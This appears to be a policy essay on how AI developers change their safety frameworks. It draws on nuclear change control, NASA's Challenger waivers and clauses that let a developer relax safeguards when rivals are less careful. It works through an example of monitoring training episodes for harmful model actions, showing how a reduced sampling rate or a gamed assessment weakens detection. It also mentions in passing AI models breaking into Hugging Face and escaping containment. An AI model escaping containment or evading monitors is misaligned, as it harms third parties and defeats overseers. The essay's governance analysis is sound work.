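In July 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing section 50.59 as part of a package that followed an executive order from President Trump. Under the proposal, operators could use calculated risk figures, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in accidents or malfunctions was minimal. They would still have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. They could also change their methods of analysis without prior approval, under a checking programme that the NRC had approved for that method.

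The NRC argues that modern computer models are often more accurate than the methods in old safety reports, but that the current rule discourages operators from using them because each switch can require a licence amendment. AI developers could make the same case about outdated capability tests. Under the proposal, the regulator would focus on the operator's process for making changes rather than on each change, which is sensible if the process is good and someone keeps checking it.

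AI developers would find it harder to copy the use of calculated risk figures. The NRC notes that existing reactors have decades of operating data, while new designs often lack extensive data when first licensed. AI training is closer to the case of new designs, since nobody has a long record of how often models take harmful actions in training.

The public had until 31 August to comment on the proposal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC later finalised a separate rule on reusing government test data, and that the commission called this rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

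### One signature to strengthen, independent approval to weaken

A developer would have to adapt the nuclear criteria before using them, because they compare each change with a list of accidents that engineers have already evaluated. A developer with a good safety case would have such a list, but many safety requirements exist because nobody knows exactly what might go wrong. A simpler rule for these cases depends on whether a change strengthens or weakens the requirement. One responsible manager can approve a change that strengthens it, and the change takes effect at once. A change that weakens it needs the consent of a person or body independent of the team that wants the change, and the old requirement applies until that consent is given.

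The procedure treats adding and weakening safeguards differently because an unnecessary safeguard wastes time and money until someone removes it, while an unwise weakening may allow irreversible harm. The developer's incentives also mostly favour weakening, and independent approval partly counteracts them.

If safeguards are easy to add and hard to remove, useless ones pile up. Managers may also become reluctant to try a new safeguard if they expect a long argument when they want to drop it. A developer can avoid this by giving an experimental safeguard an end date. Letting the safeguard lapse on that date is not a weakening, because the baseline already provides for it. The developer must set the date when it adopts the safeguard, however, or it could later retire a permanent requirement by calling it an experiment.

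People can disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a safety requirement. Restricting who may read a risk report protects against leaks but also leaves fewer colleagues able to object to its conclusions. Replacing an old test with a better one may strengthen safety requirements overall, even if some dangerous models would pass the new test and fail the old one. A team can exploit such cases by combining a change that weakens the requirements with one that improves them and describing the whole package as an upgrade.

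In the example, the team would be wrong to call the change a strengthening if it offered a better monitor along with the lower sampling rate. Even a perfect monitor could not catch anything in the unsampled four-fifths of episodes, and with three harmful episodes the chance of catching at least one would be only about 49%.

Small differences in wording also affect the classification. Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as part of the commitment, so removing an item counts as a material change, but treats a list introduced by "for example" as illustration. Rules like these make most edits fairly easy to classify. Classifications by the AI models Zhu used largely agreed on direction, but a company's lawyers would argue the hard cases much more vigorously.

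The person who classifies a change should therefore be someone other than the requester. They should treat mixed changes as weakenings, as Zhu does, and do the same when a change's direction is in doubt. This sends some harmless changes to independent reviewers, who may approve them quickly. In the example, the reviewer can easily classify the request as a weakening, because "a random 20% of episodes" is narrower than "every episode". By analogy, the request would also fail the nuclear test, because it makes a safeguard much more likely to miss the problems it is meant to catch.

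### Assessing the effect on safety

The assessors should not report to the team that wants the change. They start from the request, the purpose recorded in the baseline and the evidence about how well the present safeguard works. They then write a comparison of the risk before and after the change, including the main uncertainties and any alternative that would achieve the same saving at less risk.

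For the example, let s be the share of episodes that the developer monitors, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches when it sees them, and n the number of episodes containing a harmful action. If each episode contains at most one such action, and each catch or miss is independent of the others, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

If monitoring catches 90% of the harmful actions it covers, and three episodes each contain one, monitoring every episode gives a 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, chance of catching at least one. If only 20% of episodes are monitored, the chance of catching any particular harmful action falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, and the chance of catching at least one of the three falls to 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%.

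The result depends heavily on how many harmful episodes the assessors assume:

| Episodes with a harmful action | Chance of catching at least one, all monitored | Chance of catching at least one, 20% monitored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Sampling works well against frequent misbehaviour and badly against rare misbehaviour. The team could therefore subvert the assessment by persuading the assessors to assume that the model misbehaves more often, which would make the weaker safeguard look better. If they assume 30 harmful episodes, for example, the change appears to weaken safety very little. The team could also report that the monitor "remains 90% accurate", which would be true of the episodes the monitor reviewed.

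The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which may be wrong. If all three harmful episodes use the same trick, the monitor may detect it every time or never. In that extreme case, full monitoring has only a 90% chance of catching at least one episode and sampling has about a 44% chance, so the proposed change still roughly halves the chance of detection. The original safeguard is also weaker than the baseline estimate, which the developer should know whatever it decides about the request.

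The assessors next look for a way to meet the 99% target while running the monitor on fewer episodes. Random sampling would save very little, because it would have to cover about 88% of episodes. They suggest having a lightweight filter read every episode and pass the most suspicious 20% to the monitor. In early tests, the filter passes on 95% of harmful episodes. If the filter's misses are independent of the monitor's, the chance of catching any one harmful action is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of three is 99.7%. The monitor does the same amount of work as under the team's proposal, with far less loss of safety.

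### Deciding

The approving body receives the request, the assessment and any objections. It can approve the change, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and it must give its reasons in writing. Silence should count as refusal, since a busy board could otherwise weaken a requirement by doing nothing. The body must also state whether it is changing the requirement for everyone or granting a waiver for one case.

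The UK Ministry of Defence does not let contractors decide on their own how much risk is acceptable; only the ministry can decide how much it will tolerate in return for a military capability. A developer training a model under its own safety framework has no customer with that authority.

A team that expects a refusal can wait to file its request until a launch is close, so that any delay becomes very expensive. It can also make the change first and ask for approval afterwards. Section 50.59 forbids making a change before approval if it needs a licence amendment. An AI developer can enforce a similar rule technically by locking the monitor's settings until the approving body releases them.

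An approving body can also become too weak to do its job without anyone changing its formal powers. FedScoop reports heavy staff losses at the NRC and quotes Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, as saying the people who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A body that loses such staff may have to accept an assessment it no longer has the expertise to challenge.

In the example, the approving body refuses random sampling because a 45% chance of detection is far below the 99% target. The team then files a second request, for the filter. This is also a weakening, because it lowers the estimated chance of detection from 99.9% to 99.7%, but it meets the target. The approving body agrees on condition that, in later tests, the filter sends at least 88% of harmful episodes for monitoring, which is roughly the minimum needed to stay above 99%. If it does not, the team must return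 to monitoring every episode.

### Recording the decision

A record-keeper creates a new version of the baseline to reflect the decision and logs the old and new wordings, the direction of the change, the approver, the reasons and the conditions. The old version stays available.

US nuclear operators must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. A change made under section 50.59 also becomes part of the safety report against which later changes are judged. This keeps the comparison accurate, but each new "minimal" increase in risk is then measured from a slightly worse baseline than the last.

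A log entry can be accurate but too vague to be useful. "Updated monitoring procedure" could describe replacing full monitoring with random sampling, adding the filter, or doubling the number of monitors. If the log records only approvals, a team could resubmit a rejected request to a different approver who does not know about the refusal. The log in the example therefore contains both requests, including the 45% figure that led to the first one's rejection.

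### Verifying afterwards

Approval is based on predictions, which have to be checked after the change is made. Inspectors who did not propose or make the change compare the working system with the approved text and test whether any conditions of approval are met. The approving body should agree in advance what will follow from their findings, because otherwise a failed test leads to another negotiation.

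Two months after the developer installs the filter, its inspectors add 200 harmful test episodes to the stream. The filter passes 140 of them (70%) to the monitor, but the approving body required 88%. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of three harmful episodes is about 95%, which is below the target. The filter had performed better in early tests because those episodes came from an older model, whose harmful actions were easier to spot. Full monitoring resumes the same day, and the team can apply again when it has a better filter.

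The result would have been different if the team had chosen the test episodes, since it could have picked ones the filter handled well. Teams can also reduce verification to checking that the paperwork is complete, or delay it until the training run is over. Inspectors need access to the running system and a test date that the team cannot move.

### What developers' frameworks contain

Developers' current frameworks have some of these parts and are strongest on the baseline and the record. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes a changelog that goes back to the first version in 2023. Practice varies widely, however, and xAI has made revisions without explaining them.

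Frameworks also assign some responsibility for decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards. The leadership still makes those decisions and is also responsible for the company's products and revenue, so the committee's oversight is not independent consent.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to formal change control. Its "Framework change management" section has separate parts on the process for updating and approving the framework and on assessing it. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May to explain how its practices align with Californian and European law, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Three months later, Axios reported a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. That rewrite could show whether changes to the Preparedness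 Framework go through a comparable process.

Anthropic has adopted something like the asymmetric rule for one type of decision. Williams and Freund report that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed with a model partly on the basis of marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other developers are already creating. Arguing that rivals are doing the same thing thus brings more scrutiny. However, this rule governs decisions to develop and deploy models, not changes to the policy's wording.

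The clearest gap in the public record is whether each change strengthens or weakens a requirement, as the many partially announced changes in Zhu's count show. Safety assessments of individual changes are also hard to find. A redline, changelog or long announcement can leave out any comparison of the risk before and after each edit, and none of them would reveal a request that an approver rejected. There is even less public information about whether anyone later verified a change.

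Many of the safety settings a developer might weaken are also too detailed to appear in a framework. A sampling rate like the one in the example could well be set in an internal file, and the developer could cut it from 100% to 20% without changing a framework that promises only "appropriate monitoring". Change control would cover that setting only if the developer had included the file in its baseline, as the IET's engineers recommend for software and AI tools.

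## Waivers and clauses that excuse a developer when rivals are less careful

If an organisation grants a waiver whenever a requirement would get in the way, the requirement no longer constrains it, even though the text stays the same. NASA did this with a safety constraint on the Space Shuttle's boosters in the six months before it lost Challenger in January 1986. Some AI developers' frameworks include a standing exception that lets them relax safeguards if a competitor is less careful.

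### The Shuttle's booster seals

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built each of the shuttle's two boosters from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup in case hot gas got past the first. NASA required systems like this to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission successfully after one failure.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA came to waive that requirement. A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joints open, though engineers had expected it to close them. In 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, accepted that the backup ring might not work once the motor reached 40% of its maximum pressure. The joint therefore no longer met the requirement, and NASA waived it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials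 said NASA approved the waiver so that the launch could go ahead. The man who signed it denied this. Another manager involved thought the backup would still work in all but extreme cases. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents still described the joint as having a backup long afterwards.

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight in April and found that the first ring had never sealed. Hot gas had damaged the backup ring and eroded the first by 0.171 inches, although the engineers' model put the maximum at 0.090 inches. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, placed a launch constraint on later flights. Under a Marshall rule from 1980, a constraint applied until staff had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the flight in question.

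Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next seven flights, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. The commission's hearing record lists the first six, and its table of seal damage shows what inspectors found after each.

| Flight | Launch date | Damage to the booster seals |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on one ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint |
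| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint; gas past the first ring in two other joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints; gas past the first ring in one of them |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and one other joint; gas past the first ring in the other nozzle joint |
| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | Vehicle and crew lost |

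Gas eroded a ring or got past one on four of the six flights before Challenger's, so it was no longer reasonable to conclude that the problem would not occur. Mulloy applied a looser test. He told the commission that a constraint meant "we have to address the observations" at the review before each flight, by showing that the damage was within past experience and that earlier analysis still held. Under that test, each damaged ring added to the past experience he used to judge the next one.

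Marshall's main remedy also backfired. Staff raised the air pressure used to check the joints for leaks, because putty in the joint could hide a bad seal at lower pressure. But the air blew holes in the putty, which was meant to protect the rings, and jets of hot gas could then get through. The share of flights with damage to the nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in test pressure, and to 88% after the second. Mulloy acknowledged to the commission that the leak check could cause the holes.

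Mulloy had imposed the constraint and was responsible for declaring the boosters ready to launch. According to a handwritten note on the problem report, the project manager could lift the constraint. NASA's rules required staff to report constraints to the next higher level of management, but the commission found that the senior managers reviewing Challenger's readiness did not know about the constraint or the six earlier waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone knew, but the commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork from the reviews.

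The waivers did not directly cause the accident. Mulloy had imposed the constraint because of the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a joint between two segments, and Marshall's tracking report listed no constraint for that kind of joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion model had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. An independent approver might have raised the same point in July 1985.

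### How exceptions come to seem normal

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist whose work Zhu drew on, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes a cycle that begins when engineers see a sign of danger and officially acknowledge that the risk has risen. They study the problem, find grounds for thinking it tolerable, and record it as an acceptable risk. Once the shuttle has flown and returned, damage that had alarmed people counts as expected, and the next review starts from that assumption. Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

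The designers of the space shuttle's booster O-rings had not expected hot gas to touch them. Once erosion appeared, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA kept flying with a margin of 0.005 inches. By February 1985, gas had got past a ring and heated the backup, and Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

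In Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules, which made waivers a routine formal step. If she is right, requiring a form and a signature may make things worse, because the paperwork makes an exception look as though someone has dealt with it.

But some engineers did not see the damage as normal. Marshall engineers called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in 1979, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management that a failure could cost lives. Vaughan attributes the failure to act partly to the loss of detail as information moved up the hierarchy. The engineers who objected also had no power to refuse a waiver.

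### The independent technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it largely as a maintenance problem, although the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and that alone could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, so that a programme manager could no longer reclassify an unexpected event as routine. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

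NASA adopted the idea and then weakened it. It first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named senior engineers. By 2007, it had spread technical authority more widely among engineering, safety and medical officials outside the programme's chain of command, many of them at its field centres. A programme manager therefore still needs the agreement of people outside the programme, but no single body controls every requirement and waiver. Officials close to the work understand it better but face more local pressure to keep it moving.

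### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

NASA's managers had to grant a new waiver of the launch constraint for each flight. A developer can instead write the exception into its framework in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 considers the possibility that another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that type of capability. It must also meet three conditions:

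- It judges that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions give the public notice and set a minimum level of protection, neither of which NASA's waivers did. But OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. The clause does not name an approver or set an end date, and OpenAI would not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved. If the rival were a small company with few users, OpenAI could cut its own safeguards to just above that company's level, even though far more people use its systems.

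The framework also allows the same reasoning, less conspicuously, when the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have already released and how they protect it. A careless release by another company could therefore make modest safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary assessment. The framework does not specify whether the three conditions would apply in that case.

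At least one of OpenAI's capability thresholds has a fixed baseline. To judge how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases cannot make a dangerous model seem less dangerous by comparison. OpenAI could also set a fixed standard for safeguards.

OpenAI's separate document for Californian and European law is more strictly worded. In its sections on accepting and reducing risk, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and makes no exception for when rivals are less careful. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and could take rivals into account when it does.

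### Equivalents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The clause lacked OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival, but it committed Anthropic to acknowledging the overall risk and investing in persuading the US government to regulate if it lowered its safeguards.

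Anthropic later promised to delay only if it has a significant lead. This seems to be a broader excuse than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could use it even when a close rival is careful. However, Anthropic's procedure is stronger, because its board and trustees must approve decisions that rely on marginal risk.

Google DeepMind had the loosest wording of the three. In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The clause did not require a confirmed release by a rival, a public notice or a minimum level of protection. The company reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers use them.

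### The rewrite OpenAI promised

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, which could change the clause on rivals. OpenAI said the new version would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the capabilities of future models. It gave no publication date and did not mention the clause.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by November 2026, so the clause remains in the latest public version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the existing framework. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

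OpenAI said in that version that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It did tighten its safeguards as Astra approached the threshold. But its current published rules for Critical models, which include permission to relax safeguards if a rival is careless, were written before it had any such models.

### Whether one company's restraint reduces risk

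The argument for clauses like OpenAI's has four premises. The first is that a safeguard matters only for how it affects total risk to the world, whichever company's model causes the harm. Critics can accept this premise and still reject the clauses.

The second premise is that a rival has already created the danger. A developer can test a rival's public product, but it cannot easily see the rival's monitoring or internal security, and it knows even less about the rival's unreleased models. OpenAI is right to require rigorous confirmation, but it would be judging its own evidence.

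The third premise is that the company's own safeguards then achieve little, because anyone it turns away can use the rival's model. This is plausible for misuse if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It does not hold for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a rival's carelessness would not have made the breach less likely or less harmful. Every additional poorly contained model adds another chance of an escape. Because OpenAI's clause covers all the safeguards for a type of capability, OpenAI could use it to relax protections against the model itself as well as against malicious users. A clause limited to misuse would fit the argument better.

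The fourth premise is that restraint burdens both legitimate users and, as Anthropic argued about pausing, the careful company. This is much less convincing for a single filter or monitoring system, which may slow a company down only slightly.

Even if all four premises hold for one company, several companies acting on them can do damage that none of them would cause alone. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe through a model that escapes their control, and that these chances are independent. Then:

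total risk = 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If one developer relaxes its safeguards and its own chance doubles to 2%, the total rises to 5.9%. The developer might well say that this is not a meaningful increase. If the other four then reason in the same way, the total becomes:

total risk = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

The total has nearly doubled in five steps of about one percentage point each. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn of this kind of collective weakening.

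OpenAI's third condition offers some protection. If every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it cited, none could use the clause to fall below the least careful developer, and standards would settle just above that level. This works only if developers measure protection in the same way. If two companies each consider themselves more careful than the other, each can cite the other and keep lowering its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies weakened or voided their pause pledges, which is consistent with this kind of decline but does not show that any of them did so because of another.

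### What a sound waiver contains

A sound waiver has a named approver, a reason, compensating measures and an expiry date, and it is included in a public count. For example, the invented developer from the earlier example has a baseline that requires a monitor to review every training episode, but a team now wants to train for ten days on tasks whose logs the monitor cannot yet read.

The approver should be a named person who works outside the team and is not responsible for its deadline. Naming a person lets others ask later what that person knew. The record of the decision should include any objections, so that whoever considers the next request sees a warning like Boisjoly's.

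The reason for a waiver has to be specific to the case. For example, a team could seek a waiver because the monitor cannot read the new logs until engineers finish an update, since that problem is temporary. If the team's reason is that monitoring is expensive, which applies equally to every run, it is arguing for a change to the requirement and should file a change request, which goes through the full assessment.

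Compensating measures reduce the extra risk while the waiver lasts. The developer could cut the sandbox's connection to outside networks and have staff read a sample of the logs by hand. Someone must check that these measures work and that they do not create a new problem the way Marshall's leak check did.

The waiver expires after ten days, and training then stops unless the monitor can read the logs. To renew it, the team would need new evidence and the consent of someone more senior than the first approver. After a second renewal, the developer should treat the exception as a permanent weakening and send it through change control. A waiver based on a rival's carelessness needs an expiry date too, because the rival may improve its safeguards or withdraw its model.

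Finally, the developer publishes how many waivers it has granted and refused for each requirement, and how often the requirement applied. Readers need the last figure because seven waivers is a lot if there were only seven launches. The developer can publish these figures without telling attackers which safeguard is off or when. It should list each requirement separately, because a combined total could hide a waiver for its own largest training run among hundreds of harmless exemptions for vaccine laboratories.

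## Laws that require changes to be published and justified

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted rules for developers that revise their safety frameworks. Most of these rules allow the change but require the developer to disclose the new text to the public or a regulator and give a reason.

To test how far each set of rules restricts a developer, suppose a company has promised in its framework to stop training any model that reaches a critical capability level until certain safeguards are in place. As its newest model approaches that level, the company deletes the promise and posts a frank explanation that its closest rivals would carry on training and that it does not want to fall behind.

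### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

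Such a company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. Another is how it revises the framework, including what triggers an update. The company must also comply with its framework, so a promise that was once voluntary becomes a legal duty, but only until the company removes it.

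The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. A looser rule could therefore apply inside the company for up to a month before outsiders learn of it. No official has to accept the justification, so a poor reason is enough if it is given honestly. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

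SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. Zhu applies the word "material" to individual commitments, but the law refers to a modification of the framework, so a company could argue that loosening one commitment out of seventy leaves the framework largely unchanged. Deleting a stopping rule would be material on almost any reading. Lawyers could disagree about an edit like Google DeepMind's replacement of a doubling with "historical rates". Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but "material modification" is not one of the terms it must review.

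A developer that reinterprets a requirement has not modified its framework, so it has no change to publish. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the question under SB 53 was whether OpenAI had complied with its framework as written. A developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The amount depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

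In the hypothetical case, SB 53 does little more than make the deletion public. The company must publish the new text within 30 days with a justification, and its frank explanation will meet that requirement. The company would have risked a penalty if it had kept the rule and continued training anyway, but deleting the rule first removes the duty it would have broken.

The company must comply with its framework, but SB 53 does not specify whether the old or new version applies between a change and its publication. If the old version applies, the company must publish the new one before following it, but it could do so on the day it makes the change.

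Making promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less, since adopting a stopping rule exposes a company to legal risk. The evidence so far does not show developers doing this. By Zhu's count, weakenings made up 78% of material changes to existing commitments in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% in revisions after it. But there are too few revisions to rule the effect out, and a count of changes would miss promises that developers never made.

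SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. An ordinary contract to supply a model would probably not conflict with the duty to publish a framework, but one that required secrecy about the model's safeguards might.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts prepared the Code, which is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta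 declined to sign, citing harm to innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to a fuller revision procedure than California's. It must describe in its framework how it will update the framework and who must approve updates. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework has changed.

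The company must also assess the framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that its staff are not following it. A serious incident can provide those grounds. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and list each departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reason. This list could reveal unannounced failures to meet a requirement, though it relies on the company to report them.

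The company then has five business days to give the unredacted update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The five days start when the update is "confirmed", meaning that it has received whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. The AI Office therefore receives the update after the decision has been made and has no vote on it. The public may see less than it would in California. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework and updates, and only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would undermine its safeguards.

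The Code goes further than SB 53 in the invented case because it contains its own stopping rule. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must take measures to make them acceptable before it proceeds. The company can delete its own promise to stop, but it remains committed to the Code's general rule while it adheres to the Code.

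A signatory that deleted a rule would also need to replace it, because its framework must contain criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin, and must describe the safeguards needed at each level of risk. For the main listed risks, the levels must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The framework as a whole must be "at least state-of-the-art".

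These conditions give the company wide discretion, because it writes the criteria and decides whether a model meets them. It could replace "stop at the critical level" with "continue if monitoring catches most attempts to escape" and find the remaining risk acceptable. The state of the art also depends partly on what other developers do. If most of them drop their promises to pause, it becomes harder to argue that a good framework needs such a promise. The AI Office would have the full text and changelog, and could still reject the company's reasoning.

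The Code carries no fines, but the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the AI Act, up to a maximum under Article 101 of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. A signatory uses the Code as evidence that it has met the Act's requirements, although under the Code's own terms this evidence is not conclusive. If the company in the example stopped following the Code, the Commission would have to show that it had breached the Act, and the company would lose its most convenient defence. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

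### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its present form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois later enacted SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one template.

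New York requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The developer must update the framework every year, or sooner after a material modification, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. Under this law too, the company in the example could delete its stopping rule and would then have to comply only with the rest of its framework.

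The revision rule in Illinois matches California's. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of California's SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

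MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that auditors must evaluate whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer must publish a summary. This addresses a weakness in the other state laws, because an auditor with access to a company's records can discover that staff have stopped running a test that the company still promises in its framework.

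An audit gives much less protection against a developer that openly deletes a safety requirement. Akerman, another law firm, compares SB 315 to federal securities law, under which companies must disclose the facts and investors judge them. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its stated protocols, and Illinois does not decide whether those protocols are good. In the invented case, an auditor could check whether the company had obeyed its stopping rule until the day it deleted the rule, but after that the company could train past the critical level and still pass the audit.

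These laws have had little time to produce enforcement cases. New York's enforcement does not begin until January 2027. California's attorney general and the European Commission both had enforcement powers in the second half of 2026, but it is unclear whether either has used them over a revised framework. Without a decided case, developers can rely only on the wording of the statutes and their lawyers' advice to judge which changes are material.

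### Requiring a list of every change

California requires developers to give a reason for a change, and the Code requires them to explain how and why the framework has changed. A developer can satisfy both with a general statement. Microsoft's changelog entry about aligning its updates with regulatory obligations could well meet California's standard, although it did not include the fact that the company would discuss possible improvements half as often as before.

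Zhu argues that lawmakers have asked for the wrong document, and proposes what the paper calls an enumeration duty. A developer would have to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry might then read:

| Old commitment | New commitment | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss possible improvements every six months | Discuss possible improvements at least every twelve months | Weakened |

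The main argument for requiring developers to list their changes is that existing duties have not made revisions easier to follow. The silent revision rate was no lower after SB 53 took effect than before. Compliance would also take little work, because a developer has both versions of its own framework and can compare them in minutes. Anthropic already goes slightly beyond California's law by promising, in its separate compliance framework, a changelog as well as justifications within 30 days of any material update. In Europe, the AI Office receives every signatory's updates and could check a list of changes against them without new powers to demand documents.

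Zhu's own coding provides some evidence that such lists could be consistent, because the AI models used to check it produced classifications of materiality and direction that mostly matched Zhu's. However, the models were given Zhu's written definitions. A company drawing up its own list would have an interest in how changes were classified, and SB 53 does not define "material". A legislature adopting the proposal would need to define the term, and could start from Zhu's definition.

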